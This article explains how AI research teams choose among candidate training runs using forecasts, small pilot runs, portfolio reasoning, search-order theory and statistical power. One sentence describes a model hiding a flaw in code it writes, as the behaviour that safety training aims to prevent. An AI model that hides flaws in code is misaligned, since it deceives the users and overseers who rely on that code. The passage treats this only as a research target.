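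They tested the method on eight kinds of scaling problem and 65 different formulas, using runs other researchers had already completed. For six of the problems, the method could use at most 10% of the resources needed for all the available runs. For the other two, where each run needed about the same resources, it could use up to 50%. The score here is also called R², but it is stricter than a squared correlation. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the true results, and negative for predictions worse than that average.

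| How the small runs were chosen | Average R² for the large runs |
|---|---|
| Cheapest first | 0.29 |
| At random | 0.34 |
| To pin down the formula's constants | 0.61 |
| To reduce uncertainty about large runs, using only the best fit | 0.77 |
| The full method, using several fits | 0.79 |
| Every available small run | 0.71 |

Choosing the runs that needed the least compute did worse than choosing at random. Most of the improvement came from choosing runs to better predict the large ones, and keeping several fits added only a little. The method also beat using every available run. The formula is only approximately right, so including many very small runs can make it fit the large ones poorly.

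Li and colleagues warn that their method may fail when something changes abruptly at a size beyond the pilots, because neither the data nor the formula would show it. A team choosing between candidates may not need a scaling law. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting one for each of their 25 collections of text, and none chose better, for the compute it used, than ranking the collections by their results at one model size. The better formulas predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters to within about 3 percentage points, while one with more constants to fit was off by 65 points on average. An error of 3 points is respectable for a forecast but too large to separate collections that perform similarly.

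### How Hugging Face tested its changes

Hugging Face gives an unusually full account of pilots in its playbook on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that it trained on 11 trillion tokens. It began with an existing design and changed nothing without a test. It accepted a change if the test showed better performance on something the model was meant to do, or another real benefit, such as lower memory use, without harming performance beyond a set limit. Each accepted change became part of the baseline for the next test. With few exceptions, researchers altered one thing at a time, so that they would know what had caused any difference. (Teams with very few runs sometimes have to test several changes in one.)

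In most pilots of the model's design, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. Each pilot took about a day and a half on eight H100s, or roughly 300 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of the main run's total. In other pilots, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in the main run.

Hugging Face's choice of tests fits the Allen Institute's findings. The team dropped SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, because it was too noisy, and Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to predict at every size they tried. In its 1-billion-parameter pilots, the Hugging Face team also skipped problems that require the model to write out a full solution. For multiple-choice questions, it compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, without listing the options as A, B, C and D, because models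 early in training struggle with that format.

Over 100 such tests went into SmolLM3, and they were expensive in total.

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 |
| Tests for pretraining | 69,120 |
| Tests for the stage after pretraining | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |

Tests and debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, equal to 58% of the main run's total. That is a smaller share than in the projects in the first section, where development took most of the computing. Hugging Face already had a working recipe from its previous model, and these figures leave out the later work of teaching the model to follow instructions.

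The team spent over a quarter of those 161,280 hours on a problem that the pilots hadn't revealed. It restarted the main run after 1 trillion tokens because of what it calls an unexpected scaling issue. Elsewhere the playbook mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, the technique of splitting one layer of a model across several chips. The pilots with 1 billion parameters didn't need that technique, so they couldn't have revealed a bug in it. A short rehearsal with the full-size model on all 384 GPUs tests the training system, even if it is far too short to evaluate the candidate.

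Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that anything that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, while anything that helps needs a longer test. This is a sensible default, but academic papers may be an exception. According to the playbook, adding them to the training data can hurt performance, especially in smaller models. A team that tested them only on a small model might reject data that would not harm a large one.

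### When pilots mislead

The two curves in the scaling-law example could also represent two candidates that look equally good at sizes 1 and 10, with one clearly better at size 10,000. The curves could just as easily cross, with the eventual winner behind at first. Ranking candidates at a single size can't detect this. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends for their collections cross often, although noise made it hard to tell which crossings were real, and the 80% hit rate suggests that most didn't change the final order. A team that suspects a crossing can pilot both candidates at two sizes and see whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

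The length of a training run can matter as much as the size of the model. Suppose the artificial documents make up 1% of the training text and the team has written 1 billion tokens of them. In a pilot of 100 billion tokens, the model sees each document once. In a full run of 11 trillion tokens, it sees each one 110 times, and may start to memorise the wording instead of learning anything general. The team would not see this effect in the pilot unless they imitated the repetition, which they could do by using a much smaller set of documents and repeating each one 110 times.

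Settings that suit a small model often don't suit a large one. In the DataDecide models, the learning rate for the largest size was less than a sixth of the rate for the smallest, and the researchers set it by formula at each size so that bad settings wouldn't distort the comparison. The distortion is worse when candidates work best at different settings. If a candidate works best at half the usual learning rate and the team pilots everything at the usual rate, the candidate may lose because of the learning rate rather than its merits. Testing three learning rates for each candidate would fix this but triple the number of pilot runs, so it makes sense to do it only for candidates that change how the model learns, such as a new training objective.

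Predicting the right settings is difficult even with plenty of data. Of the eight problems Li and colleagues studied, predicting how learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment) affect a larger model had the worst results. Their method reached an average R² of only 0.22, and using all 2,702 available runs gave 0.04.

A more basic problem for many safety questions is that a small model doesn't do the thing the team wants to prevent. For example, a model that can't write working code won't hide a flaw in it, with or without safety training. If no candidate's pilot produces hidden flaws, the team learns nothing about the candidates, however precise the measurement is.

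### A safety question that needed new models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether leaving certain text out of the training data could stop a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers usually try to suppress such knowledge after pretraining, but a few hundred steps of further training can often bring it back. Because the data is filtered before pretraining, the researchers had to train models from scratch.

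Their main comparison uses three models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One had no filter, and another had a strong filter that removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The third had the same strong filter for the first 500 billion tokens and a weaker one for the last 50 billion. A team copying this design could train the two filtered models as one for the first 500 billion tokens and then split them, cutting the total from 1,650 billion tokens to 1,150 billion.

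O'Brien and colleagues chose the size of their training runs to suit their question. A filter can be shown to remove knowledge only if an unfiltered model has that knowledge, so they trained just until the models could score 50% on a four-choice test of the relevant biology, where guessing scores 25%. They used the rest of their computing to compare filters. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test, so the 50% overstated what the models knew. They therefore built two harder versions, one of which left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

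The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, but it also didn't stop them from using dangerous information supplied in their input.

It is unclear whether smaller runs would have given the same answer. Earlier work by other researchers on models of up to 500 million parameters had suggested the same answer, but it tested only up to 500 steps of further training. Studies on models below 2 billion parameters, which filtered out toxic text instead of scientific facts, had found that filtering sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.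 If they are right, a pilot on toxic text would have misled them regardless of model size.

One failed part of the project is relevant to the artificial-documents candidate. Encouraged by a small demonstration in which artificial text had changed what a model believes, the researchers wrote documents containing false biology and mixed them into the last stage of training. The documents made little difference to how well the models resisted, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. The earlier demonstration used different documents, a different test and a different stage of training, so its success was weak evidence that the method would work here.

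### Fitting pilots into half a year

So far, the safety-training team has assumed that a pilot takes a week. The DataDecide result suggests that a much smaller pilot may be enough for ranking. Each 150-million-parameter run used about 1.94% of the compute of a large run, and the same share of an eight-week run is about 26 hours. The team also needs a pilot of its current recipe at each size, for comparison. Here are three ways to use the 26 weeks.

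| Plan | One-day pilots | One-week pilots | Full runs | Weeks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pilots only | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Short pilots only | 12 | 0 | 3 | 25.9 |
| A ladder | 17 | 5 | 2 | 23.6 |

If the team uses forecasts to drop the five least promising of its 16 candidates, it can give each of the other 11 a short pilot and still do three full runs. The ladder gives all 16 a short pilot and the best four a longer one, but leaves only two full runs. It is the better plan if the team expects the candidates to rank differently after a week than after a day.

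Before relying on its pilots, the team should check how far it can trust them by running short versions of past experiments whose full results it already knows. Three past candidates and the current recipe make six pairs to compare. If the pilots pick the better option in all six, that is encouraging, since a random order would do so only one time in 24. Five out of six is much weaker evidence, because a random order does at least that well one time in six.

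The first pilot should test the current recipe on its own. It takes a day, and if the small model's unsafe answers look nothing like the large model's, the team can abandon the short pilots at once. If the chance of that is 40%, the ordering rule gives this pilot a score of about 2.7 days, which puts it well ahead of writing the documents, which takes ten days.

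## Choosing a set of runs instead of a ranked list

After the forecasts, reviews and pilots, the safety-training team has a score for each remaining candidate. Funding the top three can be a mistake, because each score describes a candidate on its own. A *portfolio* is the set of runs that a team funds, judged by what they achieve together, and the best portfolio may leave out a candidate with a high score.

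### Candidates that fail together

Suppose the top two candidates are both versions of the artificial-documents idea, one with short stories and the other with questions and answers. Each has a 0.3 chance of reaching the team's 3-point threshold. If they always succeed or fail together, running both gives a 0.3 chance of at least one success, the same as running one. Replacing the second with an unrelated idea that has only a 0.2 chance raises that chance to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

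Candidates rarely match that closely, and more often they share one assumption and differ in the rest. Suppose every version of the documents idea works only if the effect survives post-training, which has a 0.5 chance. If it does, each version works with probability 0.6, independently of the others, so each still has a 0.3 chance overall. The table compares three ways to fill three slots when the unrelated ideas each have a 0.2 chance.

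| Set of three runs | Sum of the separate chances | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of the documents idea | 0.9 | 47% |
| Two versions and one unrelated idea | 0.8 | 54% |
| One version and two unrelated ideas | 0.7 | 55% |

The set with the highest individual scores is the least likely to produce a success. Replacing one of the three versions gives most of the improvement, so the team doesn't need to avoid every overlap. After one version, a second adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a success, so an unrelated replacement needs at least a 0.17 chance of succeeding to add as much.

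To find overlaps, the team can list the one or two assumptions each candidate depends on. The critics' reports should already mention most of them. With 16 candidates there are only 560 sets of three, so a short script can check them all. In each of 10,000 trials, the script randomly sets which assumptions hold and which candidates then work, and records how each set did. Even rough probabilities for the assumptions will show when the top three candidates are likely to succeed or fail together.

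### When results add up and when only the best one counts

How much the overlaps matter depends on the goal. Sometimes the gains from each run add up, as when Hugging Face built SmolLM3 from a series of accepted changes. The expected total is then the sum of the expected gains, even if the candidates share assumptions, so picking from the top of a ranked list works well. But gains add up only if the changes don't interfere with each other, and two versions of one idea seldom give twice the gain.

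In other cases only the best result counts. A team that has to pick one data mix for its next model gains little from also having found the second-best mix. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model research by two rival teams and measure the benefit to society as the better of the two results, minus the cost of both projects. They reason that when several teams find ways to make the same product, society wants to use only the best one.

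Uncertain candidates are more valuable when only the best result counts. Candidates A and B from the first section have the same expected value of 2 points, but A has a 50% chance of gaining 4 points and B a 10% chance of gaining 20. Suppose the team can run three independent candidates like A or three like B. If the gains add together, either set has an expected gain of 6 points. If only the best result counts, the expected gain is 4 × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>) = 3.5 points for the first set and 20 × (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) = 5.4 for the second.

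The second set also leaves the team with nothing 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the first. A team that has promised a safer model by a certain date might reasonably prefer the first.

A few projects need every run to succeed, and in those it helps if the runs depend on the same assumptions. Suppose an argument for releasing a model depends on three studies that each have an 80% chance of working. The chance that all three work is 51% if they are independent and 80% if they succeed or fail together.

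### Which candidate to try first

A team that runs its candidates one at a time can stop when it finds something good enough, so the order affects how much it spends. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved this problem for goals where only the best result counts. In his version, Pandora faces several closed boxes with unknown prizes. She pays a fee to open each box, sees its prize before choosing the next, and keeps only the best one.

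Weitzman gives each box a *reserve value*, z (he calls it a reservation price). If Pandora already held a prize worth z, paying to open this one box would just break even. In symbols, where x is the unknown prize and c is the cost of opening the box,

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c

For a box that pays R with probability p and nothing otherwise, this gives z = R − c ÷ p. Pandora should open boxes in descending order of z and stop when her best prize so far is worth more than the z of every closed box.

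Suppose option A pays 100 with probability 0.2 and costs 10, while option B pays 50 with probability 0.9 and costs 5. Then z is 100 − 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 for A and 50 − 5 ÷ 0.9 = 44.4 for B. A therefore goes first, even though A alone is worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 and B alone is worth 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40.

If the team starts with A, it spends 10 and has a 20% chance of getting 100, in which case it stops. Otherwise it goes on to B, which is worth 40. The total is −10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. If it starts with B, it spends 5 and has a 90% chance of getting 50. Trying A after that would add 10 on average and use up 10, so the team may as well stop. If B fails, it tries A, which is worth 10. The total is −5 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 41.

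The difference of 1 comes from skipping B when A succeeds, which saves the team 5 points a fifth of the time. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of the problem's many later variants, explains a similar example by how much the first result helps with the next decision. In that example, a searcher who opens the apparently better box first will then open the other one, whatever the first contained.

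In Weitzman's own example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first is cheaper and quicker to develop, and it has a higher expected payoff, a better worst case and less variance. Developing only the first is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for only the second. The company should still start with the second, because it has a one-in-five chance of a very large saving. But starting with the second is worth 56.3 and starting with the first is worth 55.9, so a team that gets the order wrong in cases like these loses very little.

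The rule is more useful for showing teams what to ignore. A box's reserve value, z, doesn't depend on how its chances are spread over prizes worth less than z, because Pandora opens a box early in the hope of a prize good enough to end the search. Teams often reject a candidate because it will probably achieve nothing, but how good the result would be if it worked matters more when they can still try a reliable candidate afterwards.

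Weitzman proved the rule for boxes with independent prizes, where Pandora opens one box at a time, with no deadline and no limit on how many she opens. He warned that the rule's success depends heavily on these assumptions. If the team has room for only one run, for example, it should choose B. With room for three of 16 runs, it has to compare sets of three and use the rule only to order the runs within each set.

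He also thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a box whose prize is closely tied to the others should go early, because Pandora learns about the others by opening it. In the documents example, a successful run of one version proves that the effect survives post-training, which raises every other version's chance from 0.3 to 0.6. A failed run lowers it to 0.17, which is worse than an unrelated idea with a 0.2 chance. The team should therefore switch to the unrelated idea after a failure, and may want to try another version after a success. If it fills three slots at once with versions of the same idea, it can't use the result of one to decide whether to run the others.

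### When each try takes months

Delay changes the order. Weitzman's full formula includes a discount for the time that each box takes to open. If β is the share of a result's value that remains after one more run's delay, the reserve value of a win-or-nothing option becomes

z = (βpR − c) ÷ (1 − β + βp)

If a finding loses 5% of its value with each two-month run, β is 0.95. Then z is 37.5 for A and 41.7 for B, so B should go first. A should go first only if the loss is less than about 2.6% per run. AI teams replace their models often, so many will lose at least that much. Trying long shots first therefore suits pilots that take a day better than runs that take two months.

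Weitzman expects a firm deadline, like a limit on the number of boxes, to favour less risky options. The safety-training team has both a limit of three slots and a delay, so it should be wary of putting a long shot first just because its z is slightly higher.

A team can also pay to save time by running candidates side by side. Nelson (1959), advising the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel development was most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance was large, when nobody knew which design would work best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

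Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which will take another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the design will take $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes, then develops one design. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the project takes.

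| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If delay costs $1 million a month, building three at once is best. Scherer added the last row, pointing out that Nelson had left out the option of building a second prototype only if the first turned out badly. That is the cheapest plan in the table if delay costs nothing, but it is also the slowest. Building two at once is better than this plan when a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million.

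An AI team can copy this directly only if it can get more chips. The Air Force pays for a second prototype with extra money, but a team with a fixed cluster has to take chips from the first run. If a run goes twice as fast on twice the chips, two runs side by side finish no sooner than two in a row, and the team can't learn from the first before starting the second. The team can still prepare several candidates at once by writing the documents and tests for the next two during the first run, then starting whichever looks better given the first result.

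In Scherer's later calculations, the profit from a programme of experiments depended much more on the total number of experiments than on their timing. A mix of parallel and sequential work did best. For a programme that needed a 95% chance of success from experiments that each had a 5% chance, the cheapest schedule started with six experiments in the first period and rose gradually to 17 in the sixth. Modest departures from this pattern made little difference. A team unsure whether to run two pilots a week or four should probably spend the time choosing better candidates.

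Sometimes two candidates rest on opposite explanations, so only one can work. In *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, Francetich (2015) studied this case for a researcher who can pursue either project or both. If research is cheap enough or the researcher is patient, they should start with both when they have little idea which is right, and with one when they are fairly confident in it. If that one produces nothing for long enough, they should add the second and keep the first going. If research is expensive and the researcher is impatient, they should never pursue both at once. A two-month run that fills the cluster is close to the expensive case, so it makes sense to settle such questions with small runs.

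Early rankings can also be badly wrong. Scherer describes how the American atomic bomb programme initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved unworkable at the time, and the programme cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. The stakes were high enough to justify the cost of pursuing several methods, which is rarely true of a change to a training recipe.

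### Exploring new directions and developing old ones

A team also has to divide its budget between trying new directions (*exploring*) and improving one that already works (*developing*). Exploring helps most when the team has enough runs left to use what it learns.

Suppose each further run on a familiar method gains 1 point. A new method has a 20% chance of gaining 3 points per run and otherwise gains nothing, and one run shows which is the case. With three runs left, trying the new method first gives an expected 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 points, compared with 3 for staying with the familiar method. With two runs left, the choices tie at 2 points. With one run left, the new method gives an expected 0.6 points and the familiar one gives 1. The team should therefore try the new method first or not at all, unless it expects to use the result in the next half-year too. A team that plans each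 half-year as if no more runs will follow will always end it with small, safe improvements.

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research agent that increasingly favors high-scoring branches of its tree of research plans as its budget runs out. At each step, the agent either carries out an untested plan or writes new variations on a tested one, and both draw on the same budget. It chooses between tested branches at random, with each branch's probability proportional to its average score raised to a power. The power is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, capped at 10.

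If one branch has an average score of 0.6 and another has 0.4, the agent chooses the better one 60% of the time at the start, 69% with half the budget left, 88% with a fifth left and 98% with a tenth left. It explores less as the budget runs out, but never stops completely.

To test this rule, Yu and colleagues changed only how the agent chose plans. The tasks, scored from 0 to 1, involved either rediscovering published findings about AI or making code run faster. The team ran the test with GPT-5 and then a similar one with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

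| How the agent chose plans | GPT-5, eight tasks | GPT-5-mini, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Explore less as the budget shrinks | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Strongly favour the best branch throughout | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| Add a bonus for branches tried less often | 0.551 | – |
| Choose at random | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| Moderately favour the best branch throughout | – | 0.452 |

The adaptive rule came first in both tests, but the evidence is weak. Each GPT-5 score comes from a single search per task, and the GPT-5-mini averages come from two or three. Moderately favouring the best branch did worse than both choosing at random and strongly favouring the best branch, even though it is a compromise between them. There may be a reason for this, but the difference could easily be noise. The adaptive rule's lead over second place is smaller than that difference, so it could also be noise.

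The complete system, PrimeScientist, is more convincing as a way to save experiments than to get better results. Yu and colleagues compared it with AutoResearch, an agent that keeps modifying its current best attempt. In repeated searches on six coding tasks, the two had almost identical scores (0.4363 and 0.4359), but PrimeScientist needed an average of 21.6 attempts, compared with 28.4 for AutoResearch. Both had the same token budget, which didn't include chip time. If each attempt took weeks of hardware time, running about a quarter fewer attempts would far outweigh the extra planning.

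Exploring less over time isn't always right, because a failure can be hard to interpret. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) considers a researcher who can't tell whether an approach failed because it was wrong or because the problem is hard. The researcher's best strategy is to alternate between new approaches and abandoned ones. If they knew the difficulty from the start, they would never return to an abandoned approach.

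Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A run of a sound approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 30% of the time if it is hard, while an unsound approach always fails. After one failed run, the chance that the approach is sound falls to 29%. If two different approaches then fail as well, it rises to 34%, because the problem is now more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the approach. A team should therefore keep the code and data from abandoned approaches, and reconsider those approaches after a series of failures elsewhere.

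### How OpenAI ranks its projects

OpenAI's research leaders face the same choices with a much longer list. In Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, says that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen wants the roughly 500 people in research to know the priorities, and he sees how OpenAI allocates computing as one way to tell them. He says the hardest decisions are about which projects OpenAI can't fund for now.

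By the following summer, Chen put more emphasis on concentration. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), he says OpenAI is focusing its bets and directing more of its computing from the top. Each research group ties perhaps three to five bets to the main plan, and leaders allocate large amounts of computing to them. Managers also get flexible pools of computing, which they can use to support work they believe in or to adjust the official allocations. The overall plan stays fairly stable, while the order of the work and the resources for each part change.

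Choosing a few bets per group and keeping a flexible pool is closer to building a portfolio than ranking 300 projects is. Limiting each group's bets stops one popular area from taking all the top places, and the pool gives a second chance to ideas that the leaders have misjudged. The bets within a group may still rest on the same assumptions, so somebody has to check.

Grouping also affects safety work. Chen describes one group for pretraining, another for reinforcement learning, and a third for post-training and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). If each group chooses its own projects, a safety project competes first with work such as making the model more helpful. On a single list, it would also compete with the next pretraining run, whose benefits are much easier to measure.

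A company can protect safety work from that competition by setting aside a fixed share of computing for it, but the company still has to decide how large the share should be. One check is to compare the best project each group had to turn down. If the best rejected safety study would be worth far more than the weakest funded capability run, the share is too small. If the safety group is running studies that couldn't change any decision while useful work elsewhere lacks computing, the share is too large. The company has to estimate the value of both kinds of project in the same terms, including the large and unlikely losses discussed earlier.

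### Central ranking and researchers' discretion

The argument for central ranking is that a leader can consider things that individual researchers can't see or have no reason to care about. A leader with the whole list can notice that six projects depend on the same assumption. Researchers who compete for credit may keep their projects even if they notice this too. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that when the winner takes most of the reward, rivals choose projects that are too similar and too risky.

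A small example shows why researchers crowd onto the same idea. Two researchers work on an idea with a 30% chance of success and will split 100 points of credit if it works, so each can expect 15 points. If one of them switched to an unrelated idea with a 15% chance, the company's chance of at least one success would rise from 30% to 40.5%. But that researcher's expected credit would fall to 12.75 points, assuming the two still split the credit if both ideas succeed, so they have a reason to stay.

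Researchers may also stay with one approach for too long. In Wu's model, an entrepreneur who gets only part of the value of a success tries fewer new approaches than would be best overall, even though both the entrepreneur and the investor want to succeed as soon as possible. The investor can respond by offering a larger share for an early success, and the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. A research manager could similarly give credit for a well-run experiment that rules out an approach.

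The best case for strong leadership in Chen's account is OpenAI's work on reasoning, which trains models to think through a problem before answering. He told the Core Memory Podcast that the bet was very unpopular at the time because existing methods were working well. In his Latent Space interview, he credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to pursue it, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it. A vote among researchers might well have rejected it. But Chen is OpenAI's own research chief and chose to describe a success, and leaders can be just as determined about ideas that fail.

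Central ranking leaves little time for each project. If Chen and Pachocki spent a full 40-hour week on 300 projects, they would have eight minutes for each. The experts in Wen and colleagues' forecasting study had about as long for each pair of ideas and did no better than guessing. Chen and Pachocki know OpenAI's projects much better than those experts knew the ideas, but they can't examine 300 plans as closely as a good critic examines one.

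Leaders therefore have to rely partly on what people tell them, which encourages lobbying. Chen says people are very creative about making "backroom deals" to get chips. If persuasive people get more computing than accurate ones, the ranking gets worse and everyone spends more time on persuasion. A record of people's past forecasts would help leaders see who is accurate.

Frequent ranking can also crowd out long-term work. Suppose a project needs six months, and each ranking along the way has a 10% chance of taking away its chips. With monthly rankings, it faces five before it finishes and has a 59% chance of keeping its chips throughout. With a ranking every two months, it faces two and has an 81% chance. Short projects face fewer rankings, so researchers learn to propose them. Competition adds to the pressure to work on short projects. Chen says that a company can always release a small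 update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but he considers this a poor way to do long-term research. A leader can protect a slow project by funding it up to a decision point agreed in advance and leaving it out of the rankings until then.

Discretion works best where researchers know things their leaders don't. Chen says parts of OpenAI's main research plan began with someone who believed strongly in an idea and came back with evidence. Discretion also helps because independent judges make different mistakes. If a manager has a 20% chance of recognising a good but strange idea, three managers who each control some computing and judge independently have a 49% chance that at least one will fund it. They will also fund more bad ideas, so discretion suits short experiments, where a mistake wastes a few days.

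This suggests that the safety-training team should choose its full runs together, as a set, because each takes eight of the 26 weeks and a poor choice affects everyone. With two full runs, ten weeks remain for pilots. The team could spend seven of them on candidates near the top of the shared list and let individual researchers decide how to use the other three without having to convince anyone.

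## What a handful of runs can show

The number of runs a team can complete limits what it can find, however well it chooses them. With three full runs in half a year, the safety-training team has a fair chance of finding a good candidate, but much less chance of proving that it beats the runner-up.

### The best of a few tries

If the effects of the 16 candidates follow a bell curve and a full run reveals each effect exactly, the expected result of picking candidates at random and keeping the best one depends only on the number of tries. The table gives this result in standard deviations above the average candidate. The last column converts it to points, using the earlier figure of 4 points per standard deviation and assuming that the average candidate changes nothing.

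| How the team chooses | Full runs | Expected best (standard deviations) | Expected cut in unsafe answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| At random | 6 | 1.27 | 5.1 |
| At random | 11 | 1.59 | 6.4 |
| At random | 16 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| By forecasts with an R² of 0.49 | 1 | 1.24 | 4.9 |
| By forecasts with an R² of 0.49 | 3 | 1.59 | 6.4 |

The best R² that Bansal and colleagues measured was 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. At that correlation, the top-ranked candidate is on average 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations above the mean. With three runs, the team tries the three top-ranked candidates and keeps whichever does best.

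At that accuracy, one run is worth nearly as much as six random ones, and three are worth as much as 11. Eleven full runs would take this team 22 months.

Each additional run adds less than the one before. Going from three random runs to six adds 0.42 standard deviations, and going from six to 12 adds only 0.36. No selection method can average more than 1.77 from this list, because that is the average value of its best candidate. To do better, the team needs more candidates or more varied ones. Doubling the list to 32 would raise the expected result of a single run from 1.24 to 1.45, given equally accurate forecasts and new ideas as good as the old ones.

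Adding candidates helps less when they are similar. If the effects of all 16 had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best would be only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of six unrelated candidates.

The table's figures also depend on the bell curve. If every candidate is like B from the first section, with a 10% chance of gaining 20 points and otherwise no gain, the best of three is on average only 0.57 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of 16 is 2.4 above it. When most of the value lies in rare successes, the best of three random tries is on average worse than the table shows, and the best of 16 is better.

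### Telling a real difference from luck

Results vary from run to run by chance. Researchers usually call a difference real, or statistically significant, if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance of detecting a difference that exists, called the comparison's *power*, and usually aim for 80%.

If a team runs each of two recipes *m* times and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*m*). To count as significant, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 of these. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 higher. The smallest difference the team can reliably detect is therefore

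(1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*m*) ≈ 2.8σ√(2/*m*)

| Runs of each recipe | Smallest detectable difference (multiples of the noise) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.0 |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many runs. The safety-training team's noise is 1 point, so for that team these multiples are also percentage points. Its threshold for adopting a change is 3 points. With one run each of the candidate and the current recipe, the team would find a true 3-point cut significant only 56% of the time. Running each twice would raise that to about 85%, but would take eight months.

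Pilots allow a remedy that takes fewer runs, because every comparison uses the same baseline. If the team pilots a candidate once and the current recipe ten times, it can detect a difference of 2.9 times the noise, instead of 4.0 times with one pilot of each. It can then reuse the ten baseline pilots for every other candidate.

The formula assumes that the team already knows how large the noise is. If the team has to estimate the noise from the same runs, then with three runs of each recipe it can detect only differences of about 3.1 times the noise or more. With one run of each, it can't estimate the noise.

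*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies the same calculation to speech-recognition models that work better for some groups of speakers than for others. On one measure of this gap, detecting a difference of 0.5 between two models takes five training runs of each when the groups are ethnic groups in one dataset, and 94 when they are speakers with different accents in another. The researchers say 94 is more than anyone will train. They estimated the noise from only six runs, so the true noise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 times their estimate, which would put the 94 anywhere from about 40 to over 500.

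The same paper gives 2.77σ as the smallest difference between two single runs that exceeds the noise. This is the threshold for significance (1.96 × √2), which is easily confused with the detectable difference of 4.0σ. If the true difference is exactly 2.77σ, the measured difference will fall below the threshold half the time. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same threshold for its main comparisons. This is a sensible guard against false claims, but a candidate that falls below the threshold may still be good.

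### How large the noise is

Researchers rarely repeat their largest runs, so most measurements of noise come from small models. The table gives three for the loss.

| Source | Model | Repeats | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) | 5.5 million parameters | 5 runs | 0.003 |
| Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* | about 51 million parameters in use at a time | 2 runs of most recipes, 5 of one | 0.0036 |
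| *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) | 300 million parameters, trained on only 200 million tokens | 5 runs | 0.0082 |

The first figure is converted from perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. The perplexity was 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. In that project, the earlier headline result turned out to have come from the worst of the five seeds. The researchers had been slightly unlucky, but they could only find that out by repeating the run.

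For the 300-million-parameter model, varying only the starting parameters gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072. Each is nearly as large as the 0.0082 from varying both. So giving two runs the same data order probably won't make their results much easier to compare, although estimates from five runs are rough.

Test scores can be much noisier than the loss. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved copies of one run. A one-point lead on that test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

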